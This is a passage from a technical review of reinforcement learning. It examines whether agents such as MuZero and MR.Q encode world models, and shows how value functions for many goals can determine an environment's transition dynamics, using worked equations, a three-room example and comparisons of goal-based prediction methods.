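To train, MuZero takes a stretch of real play from a replay buffer and runs the dynamics function for five steps on the actions taken in that stretch. At each step, it trains the predicted reward to match the real reward, the value to match the eventual outcome or a later estimate of it, and the policy prior to match the search's visit counts. Training never compares the hidden state with the next observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

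MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, although AlphaZero's search used the real rules. MuZero also beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, in 42 of 57 Atari games. To find out how much the model contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a similar network on Ms. Pacman by Q-learning, without search. This network learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

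MuZero's procedure is clearly model-based because it plans at every move, but what it plans with is harder to classify. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which builds on MuZero, notes that the algorithm "does not explicitly learn the environment model".

### Where MuZero's model goes wrong

In theory, MuZero's training should push its model towards value equivalence. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that a simplified form of MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on a measure of how far the model is from value equivalence. But the loss covers only the behaviour in the training data. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the model on other behaviour. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task) and Lunar Lander (a landing simulation), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the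 model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward the sequence earned.

Predictions were accurate one or two steps ahead, but errors grew with the horizon, even when the agent followed its own policy. He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors in evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, since a search can't find a better policy if the model misjudges its value.

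They then let MuZero search without its policy prior, giving every action equal weight, and replaced the value estimates at the edge of the tree with random simulated play so that the result would depend on the model. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. With the prior restored, planning improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the prior not only saves time but also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. They speculate that MuZero's model helps mostly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies.

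That speculation fits Atari better than Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's Atari scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations, and that it played well with the policy prior alone. In Go, it kept getting stronger with up to 10 seconds of search per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and performed as well as a search using the real rules. The Go search still used MuZero's prior and value estimates, so the result shows that the model was accurate for plausible moves but not how it handles strange ones.

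### A model that never plans

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, which reverses MuZero's arrangement by learning to predict the next state but never using the predictions to look ahead. One network turns the state into a list of numbers, its features, and another combines these features with an action. From the combined features, a linear layer predicts the reward, whether the episode will end, and the features of the next state. The errors in these predictions train the two networks. A value function and a policy then learn from the features by ordinary model-free updates on real transitions.

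A network trained to predict its own next features could do so perfectly by turning every state into the same list of numbers, but those features would be useless. MR.Q makes this collapse less likely by taking its targets from an older copy of the network. Training the network to predict rewards also pushes the features of different states apart.

The idea comes from a result about linear value functions. Suppose the value of a state and action is a weighted sum of its features, with weights w, and the policy is fixed. A model-based learner could fit a matrix W that predicts the next features and weights u that predict the reward, and then add up the predicted rewards over all future steps. A model-free learner could adjust w directly until its average correction is zero. Both end with weights that satisfy

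$$w=u+\gamma W w$$

so they arrive at the same values. Fujimoto and colleagues reason that features which make the next features and the reward easy to predict should also make values easy to learn. MR.Q's networks aren't linear, so for the real algorithm this is a motivation and not a guarantee.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 environments against two agents with explicit world models. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined trajectories, and TD-MPC2 plans a few steps ahead before each action. MR.Q had the best average score on both versions of the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), a set of simulated robot tasks. On five walking and running tasks from the Gym benchmark, it beat both world-model agents but scored slightly below TD7, another model-free agent with predictive features. DreamerV3 beat MR.Q on Atari, using a network 40 times as large as MR.Q's. When the researchers removed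 MR.Q's prediction losses and trained everything through the value function, its average score fell on all four benchmarks.

These results suggest that much of the benefit of learning a model comes from the features. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by giving MR.Q the planner from TD-MPC2. The table shows average scores after a million steps. Gym scores are relative to TD3, an older model-free agent, and the last two columns are for HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot.

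| Agent | Plans before acting | Gym | DMC | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Planning made MR.Q worse on three of the four benchmarks, even though its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the value function. The planner chooses actions that the policy would not, but the value updates assume that the policy will choose the next action. The value function therefore has to estimate the value of actions for which it has little data. It tends to overrate some of them, and the planner then favors those actions. Their own agent, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and always uses the lowest estimate. With this change planning helps,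 most clearly for the humanoid with hands. So planning can hurt even when the model is accurate enough for it, and MR.Q's success without planning doesn't show that planning has nothing to add.

The newest comparison, from June 2026, trains one agent on many tasks at once. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) compare MR.Q with Newt, a world-model agent designed for this setting. On 200 tasks, MR.Q scored higher for most of training (0.11 against 0.08 after 2 million steps), but the final scores were similar. They attribute MR.Q's strength to its predictive features. But TD3, one of their controls, has no predictive features and still matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks where they tested it. MR.Q did better than TD3 in three of those groups, so the features help, but they can't fully explain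 why the model-free agents did as well as Newt.

### What the procedural label tracks

Fujimoto and colleagues call MR.Q model-free and say that it blurs the boundary. More precisely, the procedural definition combines several questions, and the answers differ among these algorithms.

| Algorithm | Learns to predict the next state or its features | Trains on simulated or searched futures | Looks ahead before acting | Usual label |
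|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with replay | no, stores it | no, replays real ones | no | model-free |
| Dyna | yes | yes | no | model-based |
| MuZero | no | yes | yes | model-based |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | no | yes | model-based |
| MR.Q | yes | no | no | model-free |

The usual label depends on the answers to the two middle questions, about what the algorithm does with its predictions, but these questions don't always have a yes-or-no answer. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) modifies TD-MPC2 to plan only on some steps. Across 39 control tasks, the average return was 820 with planning on every step, 823 with planning on 40% of steps, 745 on 8% and 650 on 1%. No point on that scale clearly marks where the agent stops being model-based. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) describes an algorithm that has a learned model but trains only on real data, and compares it with both model-free and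 model-based methods.

The label is much less informative about the first question, the one that matters for whether a trained agent encodes its environment's dynamics. MuZero counts as model-based, although its training never requires it to predict a state. Every update trains MR.Q to predict where its actions lead, yet it counts as model-free.

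## How value functions for many goals determine the environment's dynamics

An agent that learns values for enough goals can encode the environment's dynamics, even if it never trains to predict states. *Temporal Difference Models* (2018) described the knowledge in a goal-conditioned value function as "intriguingly close to a model". How close it is depends on the discount factor, the policy and the number of goals.

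### A discount factor of 0

Let the reward be 1 for arriving in a goal state g and 0 otherwise. If gamma is 0, only the next step counts, so the value of an action is simply the probability that it leads straight to the goal:

$$Q_g(s,a)=P(g|s,a)$$

In the three-room example, going left in the Hall has a value of 0.3 if the goal is the Lab, 0.7 if it is the Hall and 0 if it is the Store. A Q-table that covers all three goals has exactly the same entries as the transition function.

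With gamma at 0, each Q-learning update moves Q_g(s,a) towards 1 if the transition ended in g and towards 0 if it didn't. If the step size is 1/n on the nth try of a in s, Q_g(s,a) equals the fraction of tries that led to g, which is the same estimate that the counting agent would store. The table of these values has 18 entries, as many as the full transition table, so the agent is also model-based under the memory definition.

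An agent like this can't pursue a goal more than one step away, because every action that doesn't reach the goal immediately has a value of 0. For longer tasks it needs a positive discount factor, and its values then combine the result of the next step with the results of all later steps.

### One policy for every goal

The mixture is easiest to undo if the agent follows the same policy whatever the goal. Let P_π be the matrix of one-step probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy π. The *successor representation*, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, is the expected discounted number of visits to each state:

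$$M=I+\gamma P_\pi+\gamma^2P_\pi^2+\dots=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$$

The identity matrix I adds one visit for the starting state. Dayan wanted a representation that represents states similarly when similar states follow them. Janner describes learning this representation as Q-learning with a vector of rewards, one for each state, instead of a single reward.

For an agent that always goes left in the three rooms, with gamma at 0.5, the expected visits are:

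| Starting room | Hall | Lab | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1.739 | 0.261 | 0 |
| Lab | 0.870 | 1.130 | 0 |
| Store | 0.870 | 0.130 | 1 |

These entries are goal values in a slightly different form. Each one is gamma times the starting room's value for that goal, plus 1 if the starting room is the goal. For example, the Hall's value for the Hall goal is 1.478, so the entry is half of that plus 1, or 1.739.

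Since M is the inverse of I − γP_π, we can recover P_π by inverting M. Here there is a shortcut, because the agent can enter the Lab only from the Hall. Each visit to the Hall leads to the Lab one step later with some probability p, and the delay halves the weight of the Lab visit. So 0.261 = 0.5 × 1.739 × p, which gives p = 0.3.

M covers only the actions that the policy takes, so it contains nothing about going right in the Hall. For that, one needs the visits to expect after taking an action once and following the policy from then on. Lehnert and Littman (2020), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, collect these in a matrix Ψ_a for each action a, and solve for that action's transition probabilities:

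$$\Psi_a=I+\gamma P_aM\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_a=\tfrac1\gamma(\Psi_a-I)M^{-1}$$

If the agent goes right in the Hall the first time and left every time after that, its expected visits are (1.435, 0.065, 0.5). Subtracting the starting visit and dividing by the discount factor, 0.5, gives (0.870, 0.130, 1). This is the Store's row in the table, so "right" must lead to the Store. This method always recovers the dynamics if the policy is fixed and we have exact values for every state as a goal.

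Even if an agent's value functions determine the environment's dynamics, the agent may not be able to adapt as a planner would. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, point out that an agent relying on stored predictions of which states it will visit over the long run cannot adjust to many changes in where actions lead.

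### A different policy for each goal

A goal-conditioned agent behaves differently for each goal, so its values no longer come from a single matrix M. But the Bellman equation still holds for each goal separately:

$$Q_g(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[\,\mathbf 1\{s'=g\}+\gamma V_g(s')\,\bigr]$$

Here 1{s'=g} is 1 if s' is the goal and 0 otherwise. Q-learning is a way to find values that satisfy this equation under given dynamics, whereas Letcher and colleagues use given values to find the dynamics. The bracketed term is the value of arriving in s', which an observer can calculate from the agent's values. Only the probabilities are then unknown, and the equation is linear in them.

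Take "left" in the Hall, with unknown probabilities p_H, p_L and p_S of ending in the Hall, the Lab and the Store. If the goal is the Lab, arriving in these rooms is worth 0.261, 1.130 and 0.130. If the goal is the Store, it is worth 0.667, 0.333 and 1.333. The agent's optimal values for "left" are 0.522 and 0.567, so

$$\begin{aligned}0.261\,p_H+1.130\,p_L+0.130\,p_S&=0.522\\0.667\,p_H+0.333\,p_L+1.333\,p_S&=0.567\\p_H+p_L+p_S&=1\end{aligned}$$

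The Lab equation and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 together give p_L = 0.3 + 0.15p_S. Many false answers satisfy this as well as the true one. For example, the door might never stick, with "left" leading to the Lab 39% of the time and to the Store 61% of the time. The Store equation gives p_L = 0.3 + 2p_S. Both can hold only if p_S is 0, so p_L is 0.3 and p_H is 0.7.

For larger problems, Letcher and colleagues introduce *P-learning*, which starts with a guess at the transition function and adjusts it step by step to reduce the mismatch in the Bellman equations. It uses the agent's values, the agent's policy and the reward functions, but no data from the environment. They prove that in the tabular case it converges to the solution closest to the initial guess.

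With enough goals, there is only one solution, so the initial guess doesn't affect the result. But if we use only the Lab goal and guess that "left" leads to each room with probability 1/3, P-learning settles on about 0.336, 0.345 and 0.335 for the Hall, Lab and Store. These values are close to the initial guess and don't sum to 1, although a variant of the method forces them to. A model extracted with too few goals may therefore reflect the extraction method, including its initial guess, more than the agent.

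### How many goals are enough

In general, each independent goal gives one equation for each state and action, and the fact that the probabilities sum to one gives another. The number of goals needed is therefore one less than the number of states. Letcher and colleagues prove that this many goals are enough for almost every choice of reward functions, meaning that rewards drawn at random from a continuous range would fail with probability zero.

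Fewer goals are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes. If an action can lead to at most N states, then, again for almost every choice of rewards, N − 1 goals are enough when the observer knows which states those are, and 2N − 1 are enough when it doesn't. In a grid of 10,000 cells where each move ends in one of five cells, that means 4 or 9 goals instead of 9,999.

In a deterministic environment, the values for a single goal are usually enough to work out where an action leads, because the observer only has to find the state where the value of arriving equals the value of the action. For the Lab goal, going right in the Hall and arriving in the Store both have a value of 0.130, so the observer can infer that going right leads to the Store.

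*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) had worked out a version of this for rewards that depend on the state and action but not on the next state. The observer subtracts the reward from the Q-value, divides by gamma and looks for the state with that value. In the three rooms, this would give 0.130/0.5 = 0.261, the value of both the Lab and the Store. This tie is also why the false model in the previous section, which swapped the two rooms, produced correct values. The tie disappears if the observer knows that the reward comes from arriving in the Lab, since "right" would then be worth 1.130 if it led there.

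Adamczyk suggests resolving ties by combining several value functions, which could come from different rewards, policies or discount factors. But Letcher and colleagues prove that in stochastic environments, varying only the policy and the discount factor isn't generally enough. For example, suppose an action leads to one of three dead ends, which give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 on every step forever. If the dead ends are equally likely, the average reward is 1 per step, the same as if the action always led to the dead end with reward 1. Changing the policy or discount factor can't distinguish these two cases, but adding a second reward function can.

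Letcher and colleagues also tested the effect of randomness, using three versions of a four-room maze. They recovered the dynamics almost perfectly with 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 goals when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

### Features in place of states

An agent sometimes needs only a compressed model. *Successor features* generalise the successor representation by tracking features of states, such as the agent's position or speed, instead of visits to states. They give the expected discounted sum of each feature under a policy. Each feature works like a reward function, so n features give n equations for each state and action, however many states there are.

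Lehnert and Littman asked which of two kinds of compressed representation this supports. A *value-predictive* representation keeps enough information to predict the values of one policy. A *reward-predictive* representation keeps enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions, as a model-based agent must.

Suppose we sort the states into groups so that the group alone is enough to predict the immediate reward and the successor features for each action. Lehnert and Littman prove that any two states in the same group are then *bisimilar*, which means that every action gives them the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group. The condition only has to hold for one policy that chooses actions based only on the group, so the successor features of a single policy can identify groups that support a small but exact model.

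They also prove that learning successor features produces the same sequence of value estimates as ordinary linear temporal-difference learning, a model-free method, if the reward is a weighted sum of the features and both methods start from matching estimates. So the learning procedure is model-free, even though its result can support a model.

Lehnert and Littman tested reuse by sorting the 100 cells of a grid into 50 groups for one navigation task and using the same groups in another. When they grouped cells by their optimal values in the first task, some distant corners fell into the same group because their values were similar. Those corners needed different actions in the second task, and the agent failed to finish it within 5,000 steps. Reward-predictive groups kept the approximate layout of the grid, and an agent using them often needed less data to find a near-optimal route than a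 model-based agent that didn't group cells.

But the exact result depends on sorting states into separate groups. With real-valued features, information about probabilities can be lost. In one of Lehnert and Littman's examples, state A always leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. State B leads with equal probability to a state that gives 1 per step or one that gives 0. If the features of the 0.5 state are the average of the other two states' features, A and B can have identical features and an agent can still predict expected rewards without error. But the agent can't distinguish A's certain outcome from B's random one, so it doesn't have a full world model.

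### What the observer must know

Besides the values, the observer has to know which reward function each value belongs to and the discount factor γ. Designers usually choose both, so this is a mild assumption for artificial agents. But an observer who had the correct visit counts of 0.261 and 1.739 and thought γ was 0.6 would calculate a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.3. The observer could catch this mistake with a complete successor representation, because the expected visits from any state add up to 1/(1 − γ), as *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) notes. In the three rooms, each row sums to 2, so γ must be 0.5.

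The observer also needs the values, not just the optimal actions. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) proves that when rewards depend on the state and action, even the optimal actions for every possible reward do not always determine the dynamics.

Finally, the goals must be independent. Doubling the reward for reaching the Store, for instance, only doubles the numbers in an equation the observer already has. Even a separate goal for every state may not give independent equations if the policy changes with the goal. Letcher and colleagues construct a three-state environment, with a policy for each goal, in which the equations are dependent only when the discount factor gamma is 1/√2 (about 0.707). The false solutions in this example don't sum to 1, so requiring valid probabilities rules them out. Letcher and colleagues also prove that with a goal for every state, such failures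 can occur at only finitely many values of gamma in any given finite environment.

### How small errors grow

Exact dependence between the equations may be rare, but near-dependence is common, and it can turn small errors in the values into large errors in the model. Suppose gamma is 0.99 and the goal is the Store. Arriving in the Hall, the Lab and the Store is then worth 49.75, 49.25 and 50.25 respectively, and "left" in the Hall is worth 49.60. All four numbers are close to 50, so the equation relating them is almost the same as 50 times the equation in which the probabilities sum to 1, which the observer already knew.

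For simplicity, suppose the observer also knows that "left" never leads to the Store. The estimate of p_L then depends on where 49.60 falls between 49.25 and 49.75. An error of 0.3% in the value of "left" would move the estimate from 0.3 to about 0 or 0.6. With gamma at 0.5, the same percentage error would move the estimate by only 0.005.

However, the problem is with relative errors, not absolute ones. An absolute error of 0.01 in the value of "left" moves the estimate by 0.03 when gamma is 0.5 and by 0.02 when it is 0.99. Adamczyk's bounds appear to favour large discount factors because they hold fixed both the size of the error and the differences between state values. In practice, a network that learns values near 50 is likely to make larger absolute errors than one that learns values near 0.5.

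Low discount factors also cause trouble when the goals are far away. With gamma at 0.5, a reward 20 steps away is worth less than one millionth of its full amount, so tiny errors in the estimated values hide any difference between possible next states.

Letcher and colleagues give a general bound. Let W be the matrix of arrival worths, with a row for each goal and a column for each state, and let A be the number of actions. If W has full rank, then

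$$\lVert\hat P-P\rVert_1\le\lVert W^{+}\rVert_1\,(1+\gamma A)\,\varepsilon$$

The left side is the total error in the estimated next-state probabilities for one state and action. On the right, W⁺ is the inverse of W (or the pseudo-inverse, if there are more goals than states), and its norm is large when the equations are nearly dependent. Epsilon is the total error in the Q-values over all goals, for the state and action where that total is largest. With a fixed policy and one goal per state, the norm of W⁺ for the exact values is at most 1 + γ, so absolute errors stay bounded even when γ is close to 1.

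### Large and continuous state spaces

Because epsilon adds up the errors over all goals, the same guarantee requires more accurate values as the number of states grows. For a fixed policy with one goal per state, the bound simplifies to 4ε/(1 − 2ε). To guarantee a total error of at most 0.1, epsilon must be below about 0.024. With 1,000 goals, that allows an average error of 0.000024 per value. The bound describes the worst case, and real errors may partly cancel, but Letcher and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the worst case by more than a constant factor.

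The number of goals required also becomes less meaningful in practice. Recovering the dynamics of an environment with 10³⁰ possible images would take almost as many goals if any image could follow any other. Real environments are much more regular, so an observer can fit a network that assumes similar states behave similarly. The recovered model then depends on that assumption as well as on the agent's values.

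In a continuous space, the agent usually has zero probability of hitting any exact point, so a reward for arriving at one point is useless. Designers instead reward arrival within some radius, or use a Gaussian reward that falls off smoothly with distance. Algorithms that learn the successor representation with a network also have to represent it as a function of two states instead of a matrix.

For stochastic continuous environments, Letcher and colleagues replace the required number of goals with a requirement on the region they cover. Radius goals must cover the whole state space and a margin around it. With Gaussian goals, it is enough in principle to fill any small region, but the values must then be extremely precise, because a goal ten standard deviations away gives a reward of about 2 × 10⁻²². Both results assume a single policy for all goals, and Letcher and colleagues leave the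 case of a goal-conditioned policy open. In deterministic environments, just 2d + 1 Gaussian goals suffice for a state with d dimensions if the value functions are smooth enough.

Their experiments used far fewer goals than the theory for radius goals requires. They trained a Q-learning agent to move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm, called Reacher, to four positions. The agent's value estimates were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. A policy trained entirely inside this model was nearly optimal at reaching a chosen joint velocity, although the original agent had trained only on positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better also yielded more accurate models.

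Such poor values can yield such a good model probably because P-learning depends on how the values of successive states relate to each other. If an error raises the value of an action and the value of the state it leads to in matching proportion, solving the Bellman equation still gives the right next state.

In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues compared an agent trained on four position goals with one trained on four velocity goals. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But the shared error must have a shared cause, which could be the extraction method, since it was the same for both. Reacher and MountainCar are deterministic, so these experiments didn't test whether a few goals can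 reveal probabilities, like the 0.3, in a continuous environment.

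## Learning algorithms that use goals to predict the future

Recovering the dynamics from an agent's values requires values for many goals. Several families of algorithms learn these values from ordinary experience, and some also plan with them. Their most important property here is how much their predictions depend on a policy. A one-step model's predictions don't depend on one, because P(s'|s,a) is the same whichever policy chose the action. A planner can therefore use the model to predict what would happen under any policy, including one the agent has never followed. Most of the many-goal methods let a planner do this only in part, or not at all.

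### Many goals from one stream of experience

A *general value function* is a value function with its own reward, policy and stopping rule. For example, one might estimate the expected number of steps before a robot hits something if the robot keeps driving forward. Horde, which Richard Sutton and colleagues presented in 2011, learns many of these functions in parallel from a single robot's data. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed the *universal value function approximator*, a single network that takes the goal as an input and can also estimate values for goals it has never trained on.

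Both approaches can learn about goals the agent wasn't pursuing, because a Q-learning update needs only a transition and a reward. Hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this to learn from failed attempts. In a large environment, an untrained agent almost never reaches its goal, so nearly all its rewards are 0 and it has little to learn from. The method stores extra copies of each transition, replacing the goal with a state the agent reached later in the same attempt. According to *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026), this lets the agent learn the environment's dynamics whether or not it accomplished the original task.

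Suppose the agent in the three rooms is trying to reach the Lab. It chooses "left" in the Hall, but the door is stuck, so it stays in the Hall. This step gets a reward of 0 for the Lab goal but 1 for the Hall goal, which adds to the evidence that "left" can end in the Hall.

But relabelling can distort the probabilities. Suppose gamma is 0 and the agent, aiming for the Lab, goes left ten times and gets there three times. It correctly estimates 0.3 for the Lab. Now it adds a copy of each transition, relabelled with the room where the step ended, so every copy is a success. Three copies have the Lab as their goal, which raises that estimate to 6/13, or about 0.46. The other seven have the Hall as their goal, which gives an estimate of 1 for the Hall. Read as transition probabilities, these values add up to 1.46. The distortion disappears if the choice of new goals doesn't depend on what happened,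 for example if the agent copies every transition once for each room. In a large environment, though, almost all of those copies would have a reward of 0.

### Temporal difference models

With gamma at 0, goal values are a one-step model but are useless for distant goals, and a larger gamma mixes the next step with all later ones. In *Temporal Difference Models*, Vitchyr Pong and colleagues avoid this trade-off by giving the Q-function another input, the horizon τ. The value is minus the expected distance D between the goal g and the state in which the agent ends up after its first action and τ more, if it tries to end as close to the goal as possible:

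$$Q(s,a,g,\tau)=\begin{cases}-\,\mathbb E\,[\,D(s',g)\,] & \text{if }\tau=0\\[4pt] \mathbb E\,[\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g,\tau-1)\,] & \text{if }\tau>0\end{cases}$$

At horizon 0, the Q-function depends only on how close the next state is to the goal. If the environment is deterministic, the only goal with a value of 0 is the state the action leads to, so the Q-function amounts to a one-step model. At a long horizon, it is much more like an ordinary model-free value function. It predicts how close the agent will get to the goal but not the route, and it assumes that the agent pursues that goal at every step.

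In the three rooms, let the distance be 0 between a room and itself and 1 between different rooms. At horizon 0, going left in the Hall has a value of −0.3 with the Hall as the goal, −0.7 with the Lab and −1 with the Store. Adding 1 to each value gives the transition probabilities. With two more steps after the first action, the agent's best way to end in the Lab is to go right first. It then reaches the Store and returns to the Hall in time for one try at the door, which has a 0.3 chance of success. Going left first has a 0.237 chance, because the agent may get into the Lab too early and have to leave again.

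Training uses standard Q-learning with relabelled goals and horizons, so each transition can be used to train the network on any goal at any horizon. At horizon 0, the planner searches for sequences of actions and states in which each state, treated as a goal, has a value of 0 from the state before it, and picks the sequence with the most reward. At horizon K − 1, consecutive states in the sequence are K steps apart, which shortens the search but ignores any rewards in between. In the extreme case, K is the length of the whole task.

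This planner doesn't work with the sticking door, since no room has a value of 0 for "left". Pong and colleagues present the method for deterministic environments and call the extension to random ones straightforward, because the Q-function would learn the expected distance. The extension is straightforward for the learning rule, but the planner would need a different condition.

The experiments used a simpler version, in which the network predicts the final state and the value is minus the distance from that state to the goal. The agent can then choose the action and goal whose predicted outcome has the highest reward. If the task is to reach a given goal, the agent can instead choose the action with the highest value.

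Temporal difference models were tested on five simulated tasks: reaching with a seven-joint arm, pushing a puck, running at a target speed and two tasks with a four-legged "ant". A model-based method that planned with a learned one-step model learned much faster than the model-free methods but ended with worse results on the running and ant tasks. Temporal difference models learned at least as fast as the model-based method, and their final results were at least as good as those of the model-free methods. On a real Sawyer robot arm, they learned from fewer samples and performed better than the model-free method DDPG, which was the only comparison. Performance dropped when the longest training horizon was too short, and learning slowed when it was too long.

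These results come from single predictions many steps ahead, not from chains of one-step predictions. Most of the trained networks couldn't have produced such chains. In the running task, the network learned to predict only speed. At horizon 0 it predicts the next speed, but to predict the step after that, it would need the whole next state as input. Only the arm-reaching networks covered the full state. A temporal difference model can therefore simulate a new policy step by step only if it was trained on the full state and is used at horizon 0. At longer horizons, its predictions apply only to an agent trying to reach the given goal.

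### Gamma-models and temporal difference flows

A gamma-model, as described earlier, predicts the state at a random future time under a fixed policy. Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020), in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, train it to satisfy

$$\mu(x|s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,P(x|s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,[\,\mu(x|s',a')\,]$$

where μ(x|s,a) is the probability of state x. For each transition, the algorithm uses the real next state s' as the training target with probability 1 − γ. Otherwise, it draws the next action a' from the policy, samples a future state from the model at s' and a', and uses that as the target.

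The transitions can come from any policy, since only a' has to come from the policy that the model describes. But a model trained for one policy is wrong for another. In the three rooms, with gamma at 0.5, the gamma-model for an agent that always goes left gives the Lab a probability of 0.261 from the Hall. If the agent starts choosing at random between left and right, the correct probability is 0.113. Unlike a one-step model, the gamma-model then has to be retrained, although it can reuse the old data. In principle, one could recover the one-step dynamics from an exact gamma-model by the same algebra as for the successor representation, but the algorithm does not do this.

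In exchange, a gamma-model predicts much further ahead in one step. When gamma is 0.99, a one-step model has to make 299 predictions in a row to cover 95% of the total discount weight on future steps. Janner and colleagues prove that a gamma-model with a smaller discount factor can be chained to cover the same future, if each step is weighted correctly. By their formula, a model with a discount factor of 0.8 needs 59 steps, and one with 0.99 needs a single step.

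A gamma-model gives the value of an action for any reward function, but it doesn't pick actions by itself. The value is the average reward over states sampled from the model, divided by 1 − γ. Janner and colleagues used these values to train Soft Actor-Critic, a model-free method. On tasks of low to moderate dimension, Soft Actor-Critic learned about twice as fast with these values as without them, and reached the same final performance.

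Longer horizons proved difficult because the training targets come partly from the model's own samples, and almost entirely from them as gamma approaches 1. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) report in *Temporal Difference Flows* that earlier methods struggled to predict more than 20 to 50 steps ahead. Their method uses *flow matching*, in which a network turns random noise into a sample by moving it gradually in learned directions. The new network copies the directions in which an older version of the network moves the noise, rather than only its finished samples. They prove that this makes the training signal less noisy, and that the advantage grows with gamma.

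They tested the method with gamma at 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps. In a simple maze, the mean squared error of the resulting values was 8.7, compared with 356 for flow matching without this change and 1,257 for a generative adversarial network, one of the two kinds of network that Janner and colleagues had used. The improvement was smaller for simulated walking robots, but the new method had a lower value error than both in all four groups of tasks.

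### Contrastive learning

An algorithm can also learn about future states by comparing them instead of predicting them. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a network to distinguish goal states that the agent reached later in the same trajectory from goal states drawn at random from the data. The network scores each combination of state, action and goal by taking the inner product of two vectors, one computed from the state and action and the other from the goal.

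If the network sees equally many of each kind, the best it can do is to match the odds. For a given state, action and goal, the odds that the goal is a real future state are

$$e^{\,\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)}=\frac{p(g\text{ is reached later}\,|\,s,a)}{p(g)}$$

where φ and ψ are the two lists and p(g) is how common the goal is in the data. The numerator is the quantity that a gamma-model learns, and it equals the goal's value times 1 − γ. The denominator doesn't depend on the action, so the action with the highest score is also the action with the highest value, and the agent trains its policy to choose that action.

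For an agent that always goes left in the three rooms, the Lab makes up about 23% of the states in the data. From the Hall, the Lab's probability as a future state is 0.261, so the ratio of that probability to the Lab's share of the data is 1.13. From the Lab, the probability is 0.130 and the ratio is 0.57. To recover the probabilities from these ratios, an observer would have to know the Lab's share of the data as well as gamma and the reward.

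The method has no Bellman update. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) describes its scores as a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning they come from complete recorded outcomes instead of other estimates. The scores reflect the behaviour that produced the data, so the agent can't use them to work out where an untried policy would lead. If one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, no training example presents C as a real future state of A.

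The inner product also limits what the scores can express. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) found that contrastive learning guided a simulated ant through a large maze in 84% of attempts but succeeded in only 2% of attempts to stack or move two cubes with a robot arm. They suspect the scores capture the ant's position well but miss the features of the objects.

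### Successor features and forward-backward representations

The methods so far treat each goal as a separate question. Successor features can handle a new reward function all at once, as long as it is a weighted sum of known features. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses them for tasks that share an environment and differ only in their rewards. If the reward is φ(s')·w, where φ lists the features and w the weights, then

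$$\psi(s,a)=\mathbb E\,[\,\phi(s')+\gamma\,\psi(s',a')\,]\qquad Q(s,a)=\psi(s,a)\cdot w$$

An agent can learn ψ in the same way as Q-values. When the reward changes, the agent only has to find the new weights.

Suppose the agent in the three rooms has learned these features for always going left, with one feature for each room, and the reward then moves to the Store. The new weights are 1 for the Store and 0 for the other rooms. Going left is now worth 0 and going right is worth 1, so the agent immediately switches to going right. The true optimal value is 1.333, but the agent's estimate is lower because it is calculated as if the agent always went left after this one step. For the same reason, the agent can give no value to a reward that takes two unfamiliar actions in a row to reach. An agent that has successor features for several policies can compare them all and take the action with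 the highest value under any of them. This method is known as *generalised policy improvement*, and it still evaluates only policies that the agent already has.

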